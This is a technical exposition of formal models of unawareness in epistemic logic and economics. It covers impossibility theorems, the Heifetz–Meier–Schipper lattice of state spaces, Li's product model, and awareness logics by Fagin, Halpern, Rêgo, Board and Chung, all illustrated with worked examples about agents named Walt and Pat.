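After answering one impossibility theorem, Fritz and Lederman prove another, which needs its axioms to hold at only a single state. It assumes symmetry, and that an agent who is aware of a conjunction is aware of both conjuncts. Suppose she is aware of some event E. E is the same event as E ∩ Ω, so she is aware of Ω. By symmetry, she is aware of its complement, the empty set. The empty set is the same event as ∅ ∩ F for any event F, so she is aware of F too. An agent who is aware of any event is therefore aware of every event. The proof doesn't use the knowledge operator K, so changing K can't avoid this result.

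Fritz and Lederman reject the assumption that awareness of a conjunction extends to its conjuncts, at least for attention and for having the necessary concepts. They imagine Inspector Gregory thinking about whether the dog barked in the night, but not about whether Sherlock Holmes is smoking his pipe. So Gregory is not attending to the conditional "if Holmes is smoking, the dog barked". Yet "the dog barked" is equivalent to the conjunction of itself with that conditional. If the assumption held for attention, Gregory would have to be thinking about Holmes's pipe.

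Their four-state model avoids the new theorem in the same way. At state 1 the agent is aware of {1}, the overlap of {1, 2} and {1, 3}, but not of either of those events. This seems right for events, since any event is the overlap of many others and has no conjuncts of its own. It is much less plausible for sentences, since someone who has "it is raining and the keys are in the car" in mind can hardly be unaware of the car. Fritz and Lederman grant that the principle may hold for awareness understood as the ability to process a sentence, in which case a standard state space would not be adequate for modeling it.

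A standard space therefore allows only models of unawareness like theirs, in which awareness is an attitude to events, the axioms about unawareness hold only at real states, knowledge is not partitional, and awareness of a conjunction does not imply awareness of its conjuncts. A model that satisfies both symmetry and the conjunct principle cannot treat awareness as an attitude to events.

### Why the theorems do not refute the filter

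The filtered model violates event sufficiency. Its background states are ordinary, but Walt's awareness depends on the letters in a formula, so he explicitly believes "pocket or not pocket" but not "car or not car", although both express Ω. Schipper explains that the 1998 theorem does not apply to models of awareness of formulas because they do not satisfy event sufficiency.

If we run the proof on formulas, it fails at the last step. We add operators for explicit belief and awareness to Walt's language, and count him as aware of a formula when he is aware of every letter in it. Explicit belief can stand in for knowledge, since the proof never uses the fact that what is known is true. Walt is unaware of "car", so he is also unaware of the formula "Walt is unaware of 'car'", which contains the same letter. For the same reason, he does not explicitly believe that he does not believe this formula.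 Provided he makes no mistakes about his own awareness, he never believes it in any state, so "Walt does not believe that he is unaware of 'car'" is true in every state. The last step of the proof would require him to believe this second formula because it is always true, but he does not, because it contains "car". Weak necessitation still holds in its original form, for sentences: whenever Walt is aware of a formula, he believes the obvious tautologies about it.

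Monotonicity needs the same restriction. Discussing their earlier theorem in 1999, Modica and Rustichini argued that the ordinary rules of inference create awareness the agent did not already have. "Pocket" implies "pocket or car", so under the usual rule anyone who knows the first knows the second, and must therefore be aware of the car. They proposed applying the rule only to formulas with the same letters. The filter is slightly less restrictive, because Walt can draw any conclusion that stays within his vocabulary.

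Implicit belief, by contrast, depends only on events, so necessitation and monotonicity hold for it without restriction. Plausibility fails, because he implicitly believes that the keys are not in the car while being unaware of the car. Tada credits the general pattern to Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo. Implicit knowledge satisfies necessitation and monotonicity but not plausibility or KU introspection, and the reverse holds for explicit knowledge. The 1998 theorem requires a single operator to satisfy axioms from both lists.

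The first step in the proof of Fritz and Lederman's theorem fails for the filter, even though Walt's awareness is symmetric and he is aware of both conjuncts whenever he is aware of a conjunction. The proof moves from E to E ∩ Ω because they are the same event. But "pocket" and "pocket, and car or not car" are different formulas, so Walt can be aware of the first without being aware of the second.

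## The Heifetz–Meier–Schipper lattice of state spaces

The filter allows for unawareness by attaching awareness to formulas. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper keep awareness attached to events but change what counts as an event. In their model, an agent who has never thought of the car considers only states whose descriptions omit the car. Modica and Rustichini had used such states in 1999 for a single agent. *Interactive unawareness* extends them to several agents who reason about one another's awareness. It also uses no formal language, so economists can work directly with states and events, as they do in ordinary models of information.

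### Spaces and projections

Let p stand for "it is raining" and q for "the keys are in the car". Two formulas give four possible vocabularies, and each vocabulary has its own state space:

| Space | Vocabulary | States |
|---|---|---|
| S_pq | p and q | (p, q), (p, ¬q), (¬p, q), (¬p, ¬q) |
| S_p | p | (p), (¬p) |
| S_q | q | (q), (¬q) |
| S₀ | neither | (⊤) |

The state (p) is a separate state in which it is raining and there is no fact about the keys, not an abbreviation for "(p, q) or (p, ¬q)". The state in S₀ contains only the trivial truth, written ⊤. No two spaces share a state. Σ is the set of all nine states.

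The spaces are ordered by how much their states describe, and S′ ⪰ S means that S′ is at least as expressive as S. Here S_pq is at the top, S₀ is at the bottom, and neither S_p nor S_q is above the other. The order must form a complete lattice, which means that every collection of spaces has a least expressive space above them all and a most expressive space below them all. For S_p and S_q, these are S_pq and S₀.

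Whenever S′ ⪰ S, a projection maps each state of S′ to its poorer description in S. The projection from S_pq to S_p erases q, so it sends both (p, q) and (p, ¬q) to (p). The symbol ω_S denotes the projection of ω to S. Every state in S must be the projection of some state in S′, and the projections must commute, so erasing q and then p gives the same result as erasing both at once. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) relates projections to the statistician Leonard Savage's remark that a state of a smaller world corresponds to a set of states of a larger one.

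De Jager's aggregation merges states in much the same way. In the lattice, though, the merged state (p) is itself a state of the model, and agents have knowledge and awareness there too. This matters when one agent thinks about another.

The drawback of the lattice is that it has many states. Each formula can be true, false or absent, so n independent formulas give at least 3ⁿ states. For ten formulas, this minimum is 59,049 states, of which only 1,024 are in the richest space. *A representation theorem for events within lattice structures of state-spaces* (2025) derives a smaller ordered structure with the same informational content as the full lattice.

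### Events, negation and contradictions

To form an event, take a set B of states in one space S, and add every state in a more expressive space that projects into B. The result is B↑. The set B is its base and S is its base space. The event that it is raining is

[p] = {(p)}↑ = {(p), (p, q), (p, ¬q)}.

An event that contains (p) must also contain the states that add a fact about the keys to (p), because it is still raining in those states. The set {(p)} is therefore not an event. This requirement excludes most sets of states. The nine states have 512 subsets but yield only 26 events.

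The negation of an event has the same base space and contains whatever projects into the rest of it:

¬(B↑) = (S \ B)↑

So ¬[p] is {(¬p), (¬p, q), (¬p, ¬q)}. The ordinary complement of [p] also contains (q), (¬q) and (⊤). In these states it is neither raining nor not raining, because p is not in their vocabulary. If negation were the ordinary complement, someone who considered only (q) and (¬q) possible would know that it was not raining because she had never thought about the weather.

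"It is raining or it is not" expresses the event S_p↑, which consists of (p), (¬p) and the four states in S_pq. "The keys are in the car or they are not" expresses S_q↑, which has (q) and (¬q) in place of (p) and (¬p). In the lattice, unlike in a standard state space, these two tautologies express different events.

The corresponding contradictions are still the same set of states, since "it is raining and it is not" and "the keys are in the car and they are not" are both true in no state. The model therefore labels each empty event with a space S, giving ∅(S). The negation of S_p↑ is ∅(S_p), and the negation of S_q↑ is ∅(S_q). Without the labels, we could not tell which tautology results from negating the empty event. So, strictly speaking, an event is a pair consisting of a set of states and a base space, and four of the 26 events are empty.

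"And" is still intersection, so the event "p and q" is {(p, q)}. The model defines "p or q" as the negation of "not p and not q", rather than as the union of the two events, and this gives {(p, q), (p, ¬q), (¬p, q)}. The state (p) is missing, although p is true there, because "p or q" uses both letters and (p) has only one. As a result, [p] is not a subset of the event "p or q", and "it is raining" does not entail "it is raining or the keys are in the car". Modica and Rustichini blocked such inferences by restricting a rule of logic. In the lattice, the subset relation blocks them, so monotonicity can hold without restriction.

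### The conditions on what an agent considers possible

At each state ω, the agent considers the states in a non-empty set Π(ω) possible. This set corresponds to P(ω) in a standard model, except that it can lie in a less expressive space than ω does. *Interactive unawareness* imposes six conditions on Π. In the last three, S is any space no more expressive than the one containing ω.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
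|---|---|---|
| Confinement | The states she considers possible all lie in one space, no more expressive than that of the actual state | If ω ∈ S′, then Π(ω) ⊆ S″ for some S″ ⪯ S′ |
| Generalised reflexivity | She considers possible either the actual state or its projection | ω ∈ Π(ω)↑ |
| Stationarity | Her possibility set is the same at every state she considers possible | If ω′ ∈ Π(ω), then Π(ω′) = Π(ω) |
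| Projections preserve awareness | If she considers ω possible at ω, she considers its projection possible at the projection | If ω ∈ Π(ω), then ω_S ∈ Π(ω_S) |
| Projections preserve ignorance | At the projection she knows nothing, and is aware of nothing, beyond what she knows and is aware of at ω | Π(ω)↑ ⊆ Π(ω_S)↑ |
| Projections preserve knowledge | At the projection she still knows whatever she knows at ω, if the smaller vocabulary can express it | If Π(ω) ⊆ S′ and S ⪯ S′, the projection of Π(ω) to S is Π(ω_S) |

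Confinement gives the agent a single vocabulary at each state. Walt cannot consider both (p) and (¬p, q) possible, because he would then have the car in mind in one possibility and not in the other. Confinement also prevents anybody from being aware of the car at (p), because (p) describes the world without mentioning the car.

Generalised reflexivity ensures that Walt's picture of the situation contains nothing false, though it may leave things out. If the true state is (p, q) and his possibilities lie in S_p, they must include (p). They may also include (¬p) if he has not looked outside. Belardinelli and Schipper (2023), in *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures*, explain that economists want this property so that they can separate the effects of unawareness from those of bad reasoning.

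It also makes the lattice unlike the filter. At (p, q), Walt has no attitude at all about whether the keys are in the car, so he does not take it for granted that they are somewhere else. The lattice merges states, but never removes one because of an assumption. *Interactive unawareness* mentions a model by Christian Ewerhart in which an agent who is unaware of an event believes that it is false. The paper grants that this may suit some kinds of unawareness, but sets the property aside as incompatible with its own approach.

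Stationarity plays the same role as partitions in a standard model. It lets the agent know what she knows and, provided she is aware of it, what she does not know.

The projection conditions ensure that "the agent knows E" is itself an event with the same base space as E. This requires that the agent know E at a state exactly when she knows it at the state's projection to the base space of E. Preservation of ignorance gives one direction of this equivalence, and preservation of knowledge gives the other.

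Suppose Walt's possibility set at (p, q) is {(p)}, so he is unaware of the car. Erasing the weather leaves the state (q). If his possibility set there were {(q)}, he would have become aware of the car just because we stopped describing the rain. Preservation of ignorance rules this out and requires {(⊤)} instead. Now suppose Pat knows both facts at (p, q), so her possibility set there is {(p, q)}. Preservation of knowledge requires her possibility set at (p) to be {(p)}. If it were {(p), (¬p)}, she would have forgotten that it was raining because we stopped describing the keys.

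The condition on awareness is redundant. If ω is in Π(ω), then by confinement all of Π(ω) lies in the same space as ω, and preservation of knowledge then implies that ω_S is in Π(ω_S). Schipper omits this condition from the list in his later survey. He also describes a variant that drops preservation of knowledge, to study how unawareness might impair an agent's reasoning about what others know.

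Projections also supply pairs of states of mind that differ only in awareness, as an economist remarks in the fictional conversation between researchers that opens Belardinelli and Schipper's paper. A modeller can compare the two states in a pair to find out what awareness alone changes.

### Computing knowledge and awareness

The knowledge operator has almost its usual definition:

K(E) = {ω ∈ Σ : Π(ω) ⊆ E}

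If there is no such state, K(E) is ∅(S(E)), where S(E) is the base space of E. Unawareness is ignorance at two levels, as in Modica and Rustichini's definition, and awareness is its negation:

U(E) = ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)), and A(E) = ¬U(E)

Suppose Walt can see the weather but has not thought of the car. His possibility sets are as follows:

| State | Walt's possibility set |
|---|---|
| (p, q), (p, ¬q), (p) | {(p)} |
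| (¬p, q), (¬p, ¬q), (¬p) | {(¬p)} |
| (q), (¬q), (⊤) | {(⊤)} |

All six conditions hold. The nine states are part of an example in *Interactive unawareness* that has 49 states because it also varies what the agent knows and is aware of.

To work out what Walt knows, let the true state be (p, q). The keys are then in the car, unlike in the original story.

- **Does he know that it is raining?** The states whose possibility sets lie inside [p] are (p, q), (p, ¬q) and (p). So K([p]) = [p], and Walt knows it.
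- **Is he aware of the car?** No possibility set lies inside [q], so K([q]) = ∅(S_q) and ¬K([q]) = S_q↑. No possibility set lies inside S_q↑ either, so K(¬K([q])) is also ∅(S_q), and its negation is S_q↑. Therefore U([q]) = S_q↑. This contains (p, q), so Walt is unaware of the car.
- **Does he know that the keys are in the car or they are not?** This is the event S_q↑, and K(S_q↑) = ∅(S_q). He does not know it. But K(S_p↑) = S_p↑, so he does know that it is raining or it is not.

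At the state (p), Walt is neither aware nor unaware of the car, because the events A([q]) and U([q]) both have base space S_q and so neither contains (p). This is the right result, because one has to have the car in mind to say that Walt has overlooked it.

### Where the impossibility proof fails

We can run the four lines of the 1998 proof on Walt's unawareness of the car.

1. U([q]) ⊆ U(U([q])), by AU introspection. This holds, since both events are S_q↑.
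2. U(U([q])) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U([q]))), by plausibility. This holds by the definition of U.
3. K(U([q])) is empty, so the original proof replaces ¬K(U([q])) with the set of all states. Here the proof fails. In the lattice K(U([q])) is ∅(S_q), and its negation is S_q↑, which contains only six of the nine states. The right-hand side of line 2 is therefore ¬K(S_q↑), not ¬K(Σ).
4. Necessitation would make ¬K(Σ) empty, and it does hold for Σ, because every possibility set is a subset of Σ. But ¬K(S_q↑) is not empty. It contains (p, q).

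What survives of the proof is

U(E) ⊆ ¬K(S(E)↑),

which means that an agent who is unaware of E does not know the tautologies in the vocabulary of E. That is the right result for Walt. The version of the theorem that uses monotonicity no longer causes trouble either. Walt does not know S_q↑, so he cannot know any event that is a subset of it, and these are the events whose vocabulary includes q. He can still know [p], because [p] contains the state (p) and S_q↑ does not.

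Dekel and colleagues identified two assumptions behind their theorem. The lattice violates "real states", whereas the filter violated event sufficiency. For example, at (p) the sentence "q or not q" is neither true nor false.

The labels on the empty events also block the proof of Fritz and Lederman's theorem, although awareness in the lattice satisfies both of the theorem's axioms, symmetry and the conjunct principle. Walt is aware of Σ, which has base space S₀, so he is aware of its negation, ∅(S₀). Fritz and Lederman then treat the empty event as a conjunction of itself with any event. But in the lattice, the conjunction of ∅(S₀) with [q] is ∅(S_q), a different event, and Walt is not aware of it.

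The lattice differs from a standard model with nine states and some unusual possibility sets because it restricts which sets of states count as events. *Interactive unawareness* considers what happens if we treat the lattice as such a standard model. The actual state (p, q) is not in Walt's possibility set {(p)}, so he would "know" that the true state was (p), which is false. He would be deluded instead of unaware, and the 1998 theorem would apply again. In the lattice, {(p)} alone is not an event, so nobody can know it, and the smallest event that Walt does know is [p], which is true.

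### The properties of knowledge and awareness

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper first prove that K(E) is always an event with the same base space as E, so that K can apply to its own results. They then show that knowledge has nearly all the properties it has in a partition model. Agents know Σ, know a conjunction exactly when they know both conjuncts, know whatever follows from what they know, know only truths, and know what they know. Only negative introspection has to be weaker. In addition, they prove ten properties that involve awareness:

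| Property | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| KU introspection | K(U(E)) = ∅(S(E)) | She never knows that she is unaware of E |
| AU introspection | U(E) = U(U(E)) | She is unaware of E exactly when she is unaware of being unaware of it |
| Weak necessitation | A(E) = K(S(E)↑) | She is aware of E exactly when she knows the tautologies in its vocabulary |
| Strong plausibility | U(E) = ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)) ∩ … | Unawareness is ignorance at every level |
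| Weak negative introspection | ¬K(E) ∩ A(¬K(E)) ⊆ K(¬K(E)) | If she does not know E and is aware of not knowing it, she knows that she does not know it |
| Symmetry | A(¬E) = A(E) | She is aware of E exactly when she is aware of its negation |
| Conjunction | A(E ∩ F) = A(E) ∩ A(F) | She is aware of a conjunction exactly when she is aware of both conjuncts |
| AK self-reflection | A(K(E)) = A(E) | She is aware of E exactly when she is aware of knowing it |
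| AA self-reflection | A(A(E)) = A(E) | She is aware of E exactly when she is aware of being aware of it |
| A-introspection | K(A(E)) = A(E) | She is aware of E exactly when she knows that she is |

Most of these follow from weak necessitation. An agent knows S(E)↑ exactly when all the states it considers possible are in spaces whose vocabulary can express E. Awareness of an event therefore depends only on its base space, which is the same for E, ¬E, K(E) and A(E). This is also why two levels of ignorance are enough for unawareness here, although they were not for Watson in a standard state space. If Walt's vocabulary cannot express "the keys are in the car", it also cannot express that sentence with any number of "knows" and "not" added in front.

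For the same reason, an agent who is aware of one event is aware of every other event with the same base space. For example, an agent who can think about the rain and about the keys can think about every combination of the two. Schipper concedes that this assumption is debatable, because failing to connect one's thoughts might itself be a kind of unawareness. In the lattice framework, that failure counts as a different sort of limitation and is not modelled.

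The results also depend on agents being good reasoners. Board, Chung and Schipper studied lattices without generalised reflexivity and stationarity. The truth and introspection properties can then fail, as expected, but so can KU introspection. An agent with a weaker kind of knowledge might "know" that she is unaware of a particular event.

### A second agent

Suppose Walt has the same possibility sets as before, and Pat is thinking about the car but not the weather. She does not know whether the keys are there. Her possibility set is {(q), (¬q)} at every state in S_pq and S_q, and {(⊤)} at the other three states.

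At the true state (p, q), then, Pat considers (q) and (¬q) possible. At each of these, Walt's possibility set is {(⊤)}, so he is unaware of the car. With subscripts for the two agents, U_W([q]) contains both (q) and (¬q), so (p, q) is in K_P(U_W([q])): Pat knows that Walt is unaware of the car. Walt considers only (p) possible, and at (p) Pat's possibility set is {(⊤)}, so by the same reasoning he knows that she is unaware of the weather. Each of them knows what the other has missed, and neither has any idea what they have missed themselves. (The paper's own example, about speculative trade in a firm, has this structure.)

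The states (q) and (¬q) are in none of Walt's possibility sets, so a model of Walt alone would not need them. Modica and Rustichini's 1999 model has no states in S_q at which Walt is unaware of q. Schipper explains why one cannot simply add a second agent to it. Walt's possibilities at (q) would also have to lie in S_q, so Pat, who considers (q) possible, would have to think that Walt was aware of the car. In the lattice, Walt's possibilities can lie in a still poorer space, which is how one agent can represent another's narrower view.

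Each agent's view is a smaller lattice inside the modeller's. Walt's consists of S_p and S₀, Pat's of S_q and S₀, and each attributes only S₀ to the other. Walt could write down his lattice and reason with it without becoming aware of the car, which meets the demand that players in a game be able to use the model themselves. The richest space describes the actual situation, but an agent who is not fully aware has no possibility set in it. *Awareness Logic* (2020) concludes that the model has no objective perspective on such an agent's uncertainty. In particular, the possibility set {(p)} does not determine what Walt would believe about the car if he thought of it.

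Nine states are too few to model Pat wondering whether Walt has thought of the car. Each state that specifies whether q is true needs two versions, one in which Walt is aware of the car and one in which he is not, and Pat must consider both possible. The 49-state example, which has only one agent, represents differences in awareness in the same way.

With several agents, awareness spreads more easily than knowledge does. Whatever Pat is aware of, she is also aware of Walt's being aware of it, in the sense that she can ask herself whether he is:

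A_P(E) = A_P(A_W(E)) = A_P(K_W(E))

It follows that if everyone is aware of E, everyone is aware that everyone is aware of it, and so on without end. The same is not true of knowledge, since two people can know the same thing without either knowing that the other knows it. Common awareness does not require people to know what others are aware of. If Pat and Walt have both thought of the car, they have common awareness of it, but Pat may still not know that Walt has thought of it.

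### States as sets of formulas

The definitions mention only spaces, an order and projections, so talk of "vocabulary" has so far been an interpretation. The model might also leave something out, such as a combination of knowledge and unawareness that could occur but that no state represents. *A Canonical Model for Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper 2005; journal version 2008) settles both points by building a lattice out of sentences. Robert Aumann had used the same approach for ordinary partition models.

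Their language has atomic formulas, "not", "and", and an operator k for each agent's knowledge. Awareness, written aφ, is defined in terms of knowledge as before, and unawareness, uφ, is its negation. The axioms include ordinary propositional logic, the principle that agents know only truths, and positive introspection. Under further axioms, awareness has the symmetry and conjunction properties from the table above, and an agent is aware of φ exactly when she is aware of any given agent's knowing φ.

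A rule of inference replaces the usual closure of knowledge under logic. If φ follows from some premises, then an agent who knows the premises knows φ, provided that every atomic formula in φ occurs in at least one premise. Knowing p therefore does not guarantee knowing "p or q". An agent who knows p and is aware of q does know "p or q", because she also knows the tautology "q or not q", which serves as a premise containing q.

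Each set of atomic formulas gives one space, whose states are the maximally consistent sets of formulas built from those atomic formulas. A set is consistent if no contradiction follows from it, and maximally consistent if adding any other formula built from the same atomic formulas would produce one. For every such formula, a state therefore contains either the formula or its negation.

Walt's situation corresponds to a state in the language of p and q that contains p, q, kp and uq. It also contains kkp, ¬kq, ¬k¬kq and infinitely many other formulas. Projecting it to the language of p deletes every formula in which q occurs and leaves p, kp, kkp and so on. This set is the counterpart of (p).

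The formulas in a state ω also determine the agent's possibility set. A state ω′ belongs to it if two conditions hold:

1. Whenever kφ is in ω, φ is in ω′.
2. Either φ or ¬φ is in ω′ exactly when aφ is in ω.

The second condition determines the space, and the first the states within it. Walt is aware of p but not of q, so his possibilities must lie in the language of p. He knows p and knows that he knows it, so they must contain p and kp. Only one state in that language contains both, and it is the projection just described.

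Heifetz and colleagues prove that this construction satisfies every condition the 2006 paper places on possibility sets. They also prove that a state contains the sentence "the agent knows φ" exactly when it belongs to the event K([φ]). A formula is provable from the axioms if and only if, in every lattice of this kind, it is true at every state that gives it a truth value. The restriction to those states is needed because even "q or not q" is not true at (p), which gives q no truth value. Every consistent set of formulas is true at some state, so the construction includes every combination of knowledge and unawareness that the axioms allow.

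### Li's product model

Jing Li independently developed a similar model for one agent. *Information Structures with Unawareness* (Li 2008; journal version 2009) starts from a list of yes-or-no questions. A full state specifies an answer to every question. At each full state, the agent has a set of questions he is aware of and an information set, which contains the full states that his factual information does not rule out. His subjective state space consists of the possible combinations of answers to the questions he is aware of, and his possibility set is the projection of his information set to that space. Li thus derives the poorer spaces that Heifetz, Meier and Schipper take as given. Li's events also have a vocabulary, and each subjective space has its own empty event.

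The filter records information and awareness separately, which preserves a distinction that the lattice loses. Suppose Walt is aware only of the question about the weather. His information set at (p, q) could be {(p, q), (p, ¬q)}, which leaves open where the keys are. It could also be {(p, q)}, which settles where they are, perhaps because he can see them on the dashboard through the kitchen window but has not taken it in. Both sets project to {(p)}, and the lattice would give him the same possibility set at (p, q) in both cases. Li illustrates the distinction with a version of the Watson story in which Watson would have realised at once that there was no intruder if someone had asked him.

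For one agent, Li proves much the same properties of awareness that hold in the lattice. The important differences arise with several agents. *Interactive unawareness* objects to an early (2003) version of Li's multi-agent model, in which anyone who is certain of the answers to all the questions she is aware of must also know what everyone else is aware of. In the lattice, Pat can be certain that it is raining and that the keys are in the car without knowing whether Walt has thought of the car.

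The version of the extension in *Interactive Knowledge with Unawareness* (Li 2008) allows agents to be wrong about one another. Suppose Walt thinks of the car unless he is hung over, and it has not occurred to Pat that he might be hung over. Under Li's rule, if Pat has a question in mind and is unaware that Walt might not have it in mind, she assumes that he does. She then "knows" that Walt is considering the car when he is not, and she may "know" that he knows something he is unaware of. Li proves that an agent can be wrong about another's knowledge only in this way.

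The lattice rules out the mistake, because whatever Pat knows is true, including what she knows about Walt's awareness. If she is aware of the car, she can also ask whether Walt is aware of it, and she can't get the answer wrong. Li's treatment seems more realistic, since people often assume that others have noticed what is obvious to them. But it mixes unawareness with false belief, and Heifetz, Meier and Schipper designed their conditions to keep the two apart.

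## Awareness of sentences and of objects

The lattice gives every vocabulary its own state space. In 1988, eighteen years before the lattice, the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published a simpler construction, the logic of general awareness. It has a single standard state space and, for each agent at each state, a list of the formulas the agent is aware of. Schipper credits them with the first formal model of awareness.

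### A list of formulas

For one agent, the model has four parts:

- a set S of states;
- a truth value for every atomic formula at every state;
- an accessibility relation, which links each state s to the states the agent considers possible at s;
- an awareness function 𝒜, which gives the set 𝒜(s) of formulas the agent is aware of at s.

The language has three operators:

| Operator | Meaning | True at s if |
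|---|---|---|
| Lφ | The agent implicitly knows or believes φ | φ is true at every state accessible from s |
| Aφ | The agent is aware of φ | φ is in 𝒜(s) |
| Kφ | The agent explicitly knows or believes φ | Lφ and Aφ are both true at s |

L works just like the knowledge operator in a standard state space. If every state is accessible from itself, whatever holds at all the accessible states is true, so L expresses knowledge. Otherwise it expresses belief.

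Let p again stand for "it is raining" and q for "the keys are in the car". At (p, q), Walt can see the rain, so the accessible states are (p, q) and (p, ¬q). Suppose his list contains only formulas built from p. He knows p explicitly but "p or q" only implicitly. The list separates his explicit beliefs from his merely implicit ones, but it never removes a state. Unlike the filter, it therefore cannot represent his assumption that the keys are not in the car.

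In the general version of the logic, 𝒜(s) can be any set of formulas, so an agent's list may contain "p and q" without "q and p", even though the two are true in the same states. Schipper suggests that this could help model the effects of presentation order. Search engine users usually stop reading when they find a satisfactory result, so what they become aware of depends on which results come first. A modeller could treat two orderings of the same results as two different conjunctions.

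The list can also represent limits on reasoning. Halpern and Rêgo mention in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* that "aware of φ" could mean "able to compute the truth value of φ within a given time". On that reading, a detective who knows every word of a very long logical truth may still be unaware of it. An agent may also explicitly know both p and "if p then q" without explicitly knowing q, if q is missing from the list.

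This flexibility leaves the logic without laws of awareness. Halpern and Rêgo's complete set of axioms for the unrestricted version consists of the usual axioms for L and Kφ ↔ Lφ ∧ Aφ, which only defines explicit knowledge. An agent can therefore be aware of a formula but not its negation, or of a conjunction but not its parts. A modeller who wants to rule out such cases has to restrict the list.

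### Generating the list from atomic formulas

Most of the literature imposes two conditions: an agent is aware of a formula exactly when she is aware of every atomic formula in it, and she is aware of the same formulas at every state she considers possible. Halpern calls awareness that meets both conditions "propositionally determined". She is then aware of exactly the formulas built from her awareness vocabulary Q, so she is aware of "p and q" exactly when she is aware of "q and p".

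Halpern proved in 2001 that the following axioms, together with ordinary propositional logic and the usual axioms for L, are complete for propositionally determined awareness when the accessibility relation partitions the states:

| Axiom | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Explicit knowledge | Kφ ↔ Lφ ∧ Aφ |
| Symmetry | A¬φ ↔ Aφ |
| Conjunction | A(φ ∧ ψ) ↔ Aφ ∧ Aψ |
| Reflection | Aφ ↔ AAφ, Aφ ↔ AKφ and Aφ ↔ ALφ |
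| Awareness introspection | Aφ → LAφ |
| Unawareness introspection | ¬Aφ → L¬Aφ |

By the last axiom, Walt implicitly knows that he is unaware of the car. He cannot know it explicitly, because that thought contains q. Schipper finds the axiom hard to interpret and has similar doubts about any implicit knowledge that lies outside an agent's vocabulary. He compares it to Newton saying that he knows the theory of relativity but is unfortunately not aware of it.

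Halpern also found axioms that use only K and A. They limit negative introspection to formulas the agent is aware of, as in the lattice: ¬Kφ ∧ Aφ → K¬Kφ. They restrict necessitation in the same way: if φ is provable, then so is Aφ → Kφ.

### Events that are about objects

The economists Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung replaced the list of formulas with a list of objects. In their model, 𝒜(s) is the set of objects that the agent is aware of at s. An event is a pair (E, O), where E is a set of states and O is the set of objects the event is about. "The keys are in the pocket or they are not" is the event (S, {keys, pocket}), and "the keys are in the car or they are not" is (S, {keys, car}). The two events differ, although both hold in every state.

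To negate an event, one takes the complement of its states and keeps its objects. A conjunction holds in the states common to both events, and it is about all the objects that either event is about. Writing P(s) for the set of states the agent considers possible at s, the operators are

A(E, O) = ({s : O ⊆ 𝒜(s)}, O)

L(E, O) = ({s : P(s) ⊆ E}, O)

K(E, O) = A(E, O) ∧ L(E, O).

The agent's list of objects is again the same at every state she considers possible. If she knew that she was unaware of (E, O), she would be aware of all the objects in O, and so would not be unaware of the event. So K(U(E, O)) is (∅, O), and its negation is (S, O). The impossibility proof of Dekel and colleagues requires her to know (S, O) in every state, but she knows it only in states where she is aware of the objects in O. *Object-Based Unawareness* (2021) gives a complete set of axioms for the model and proves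 that its agents satisfy the usual introspection axioms for unawareness.

An agent in this model can be unaware of objects, but not of their properties or relations. Suppose Walt is thinking about his car because he has to drive to the interview, and about his keys because he cannot find them. In the model, he is then aware of the possibility that the keys are in the car, although he has never considered the two together. The model better fits someone who has never heard of a particular drug or disease. Schipper describes a related logic by Giacomo Sillari, who adds unawareness of properties by giving each agent a personal account of which objects have which properties.

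### Suspecting that one has overlooked something

In the models described so far, an agent never explicitly knows that she is unaware of a particular thing. But people often know, or suspect, that they are unaware of something. Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist because the oncologist is aware of things that could help the patient and that the family doctor is unaware of.

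Expressing her thought requires a quantifier, "there is something such that...". Board and Chung designed the model in *Object-Based Unawareness* (2007) for such sentences, including those where a speaker wonders whether someone else has noticed something the speaker has overlooked. At each state, the quantifiers range over the objects that exist there, which may differ from state to state.

Suppose the doctor has thought of surgery and radiotherapy, and considers two states possible. In state 1 these are the only treatments. In state 2 there is also immunotherapy, which she has never heard of. "There is a treatment I am unaware of" is false in state 1 and true in state 2, so she is unsure whether she has overlooked one. If she ruled out state 1, she would know that she has overlooked one. In both cases, she does not know that she is unaware of immunotherapy. She can still explicitly think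 that there is a treatment she is unaware of, because a sentence that begins "there is a treatment" is not about any particular treatment. In Board and Chung's notation, the sentence's set of objects is empty, so everybody is aware of it.

Halpern and Rêgo quantify over formulas instead of objects. They write ∃x for "there is a formula x", so K∃x¬Ax means that the agent knows there is some formula she is unaware of. In one of their examples, a broker knows that Amazon will announce a huge increase in earnings, and this has not occurred to an investor. The investor does know that the broker is aware of something he is not:

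K₁∃x(A₂x ∧ ¬A₁x), where agent 1 is the investor and agent 2 the broker.

Moving the quantifier to the front gives ∃xK₁(A₂x ∧ ¬A₁x), which means that there is a specific formula of which the investor knows that the broker is aware and he is not. He cannot know this if his awareness is propositionally determined, since he would have to be aware of the formula to know it. (The variable x can stand only for formulas without quantifiers. Otherwise "every formula is true" would be one of the formulas it refers to, and its truth would depend on itself.)

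The first version of this logic, from 2006, could not represent an agent who was unsure whether she had overlooked anything. An agent is aware of the same sentences at every state she considers possible, and in this version all states also had the same language. If she is aware of every sentence in the language at one of these states, she is aware of every sentence at all of them. She must therefore be certain that she is aware of everything or certain that she is not.

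*Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) solved this problem by giving each state its own language. Suppose an agent is aware only of p and considers two states possible. The first state's language contains only the letter p, and the second's contains p and q. She is aware of everything expressible in the first state but not in the second, so she does not know whether there is anything she is unaware of. Board and Chung independently found the problem in the 2006 logic and proposed the same remedy.

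She can consider possible a state described with the letter q, even though she is unaware of q, because Halpern and Rêgo treat q only as a label for something she might be missing. Replacing it with another unfamiliar letter throughout the model would not change what she knows. But the number of labels matters. Suppose she thinks there may be one thing that a colleague has noticed and she has not, and another that both of them have missed but a third person has noticed. She then needs to consider possible a state with at least two such labels.

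An agent can also have partial information about what she is unaware of. She may know, for example, that the oncologist knows some fact she has never thought of. Halpern and Rêgo remark that she might learn enough about this fact to describe it to others, and that speakers of a natural language would then invent a name for it. They leave this kind of change in the language to future work.

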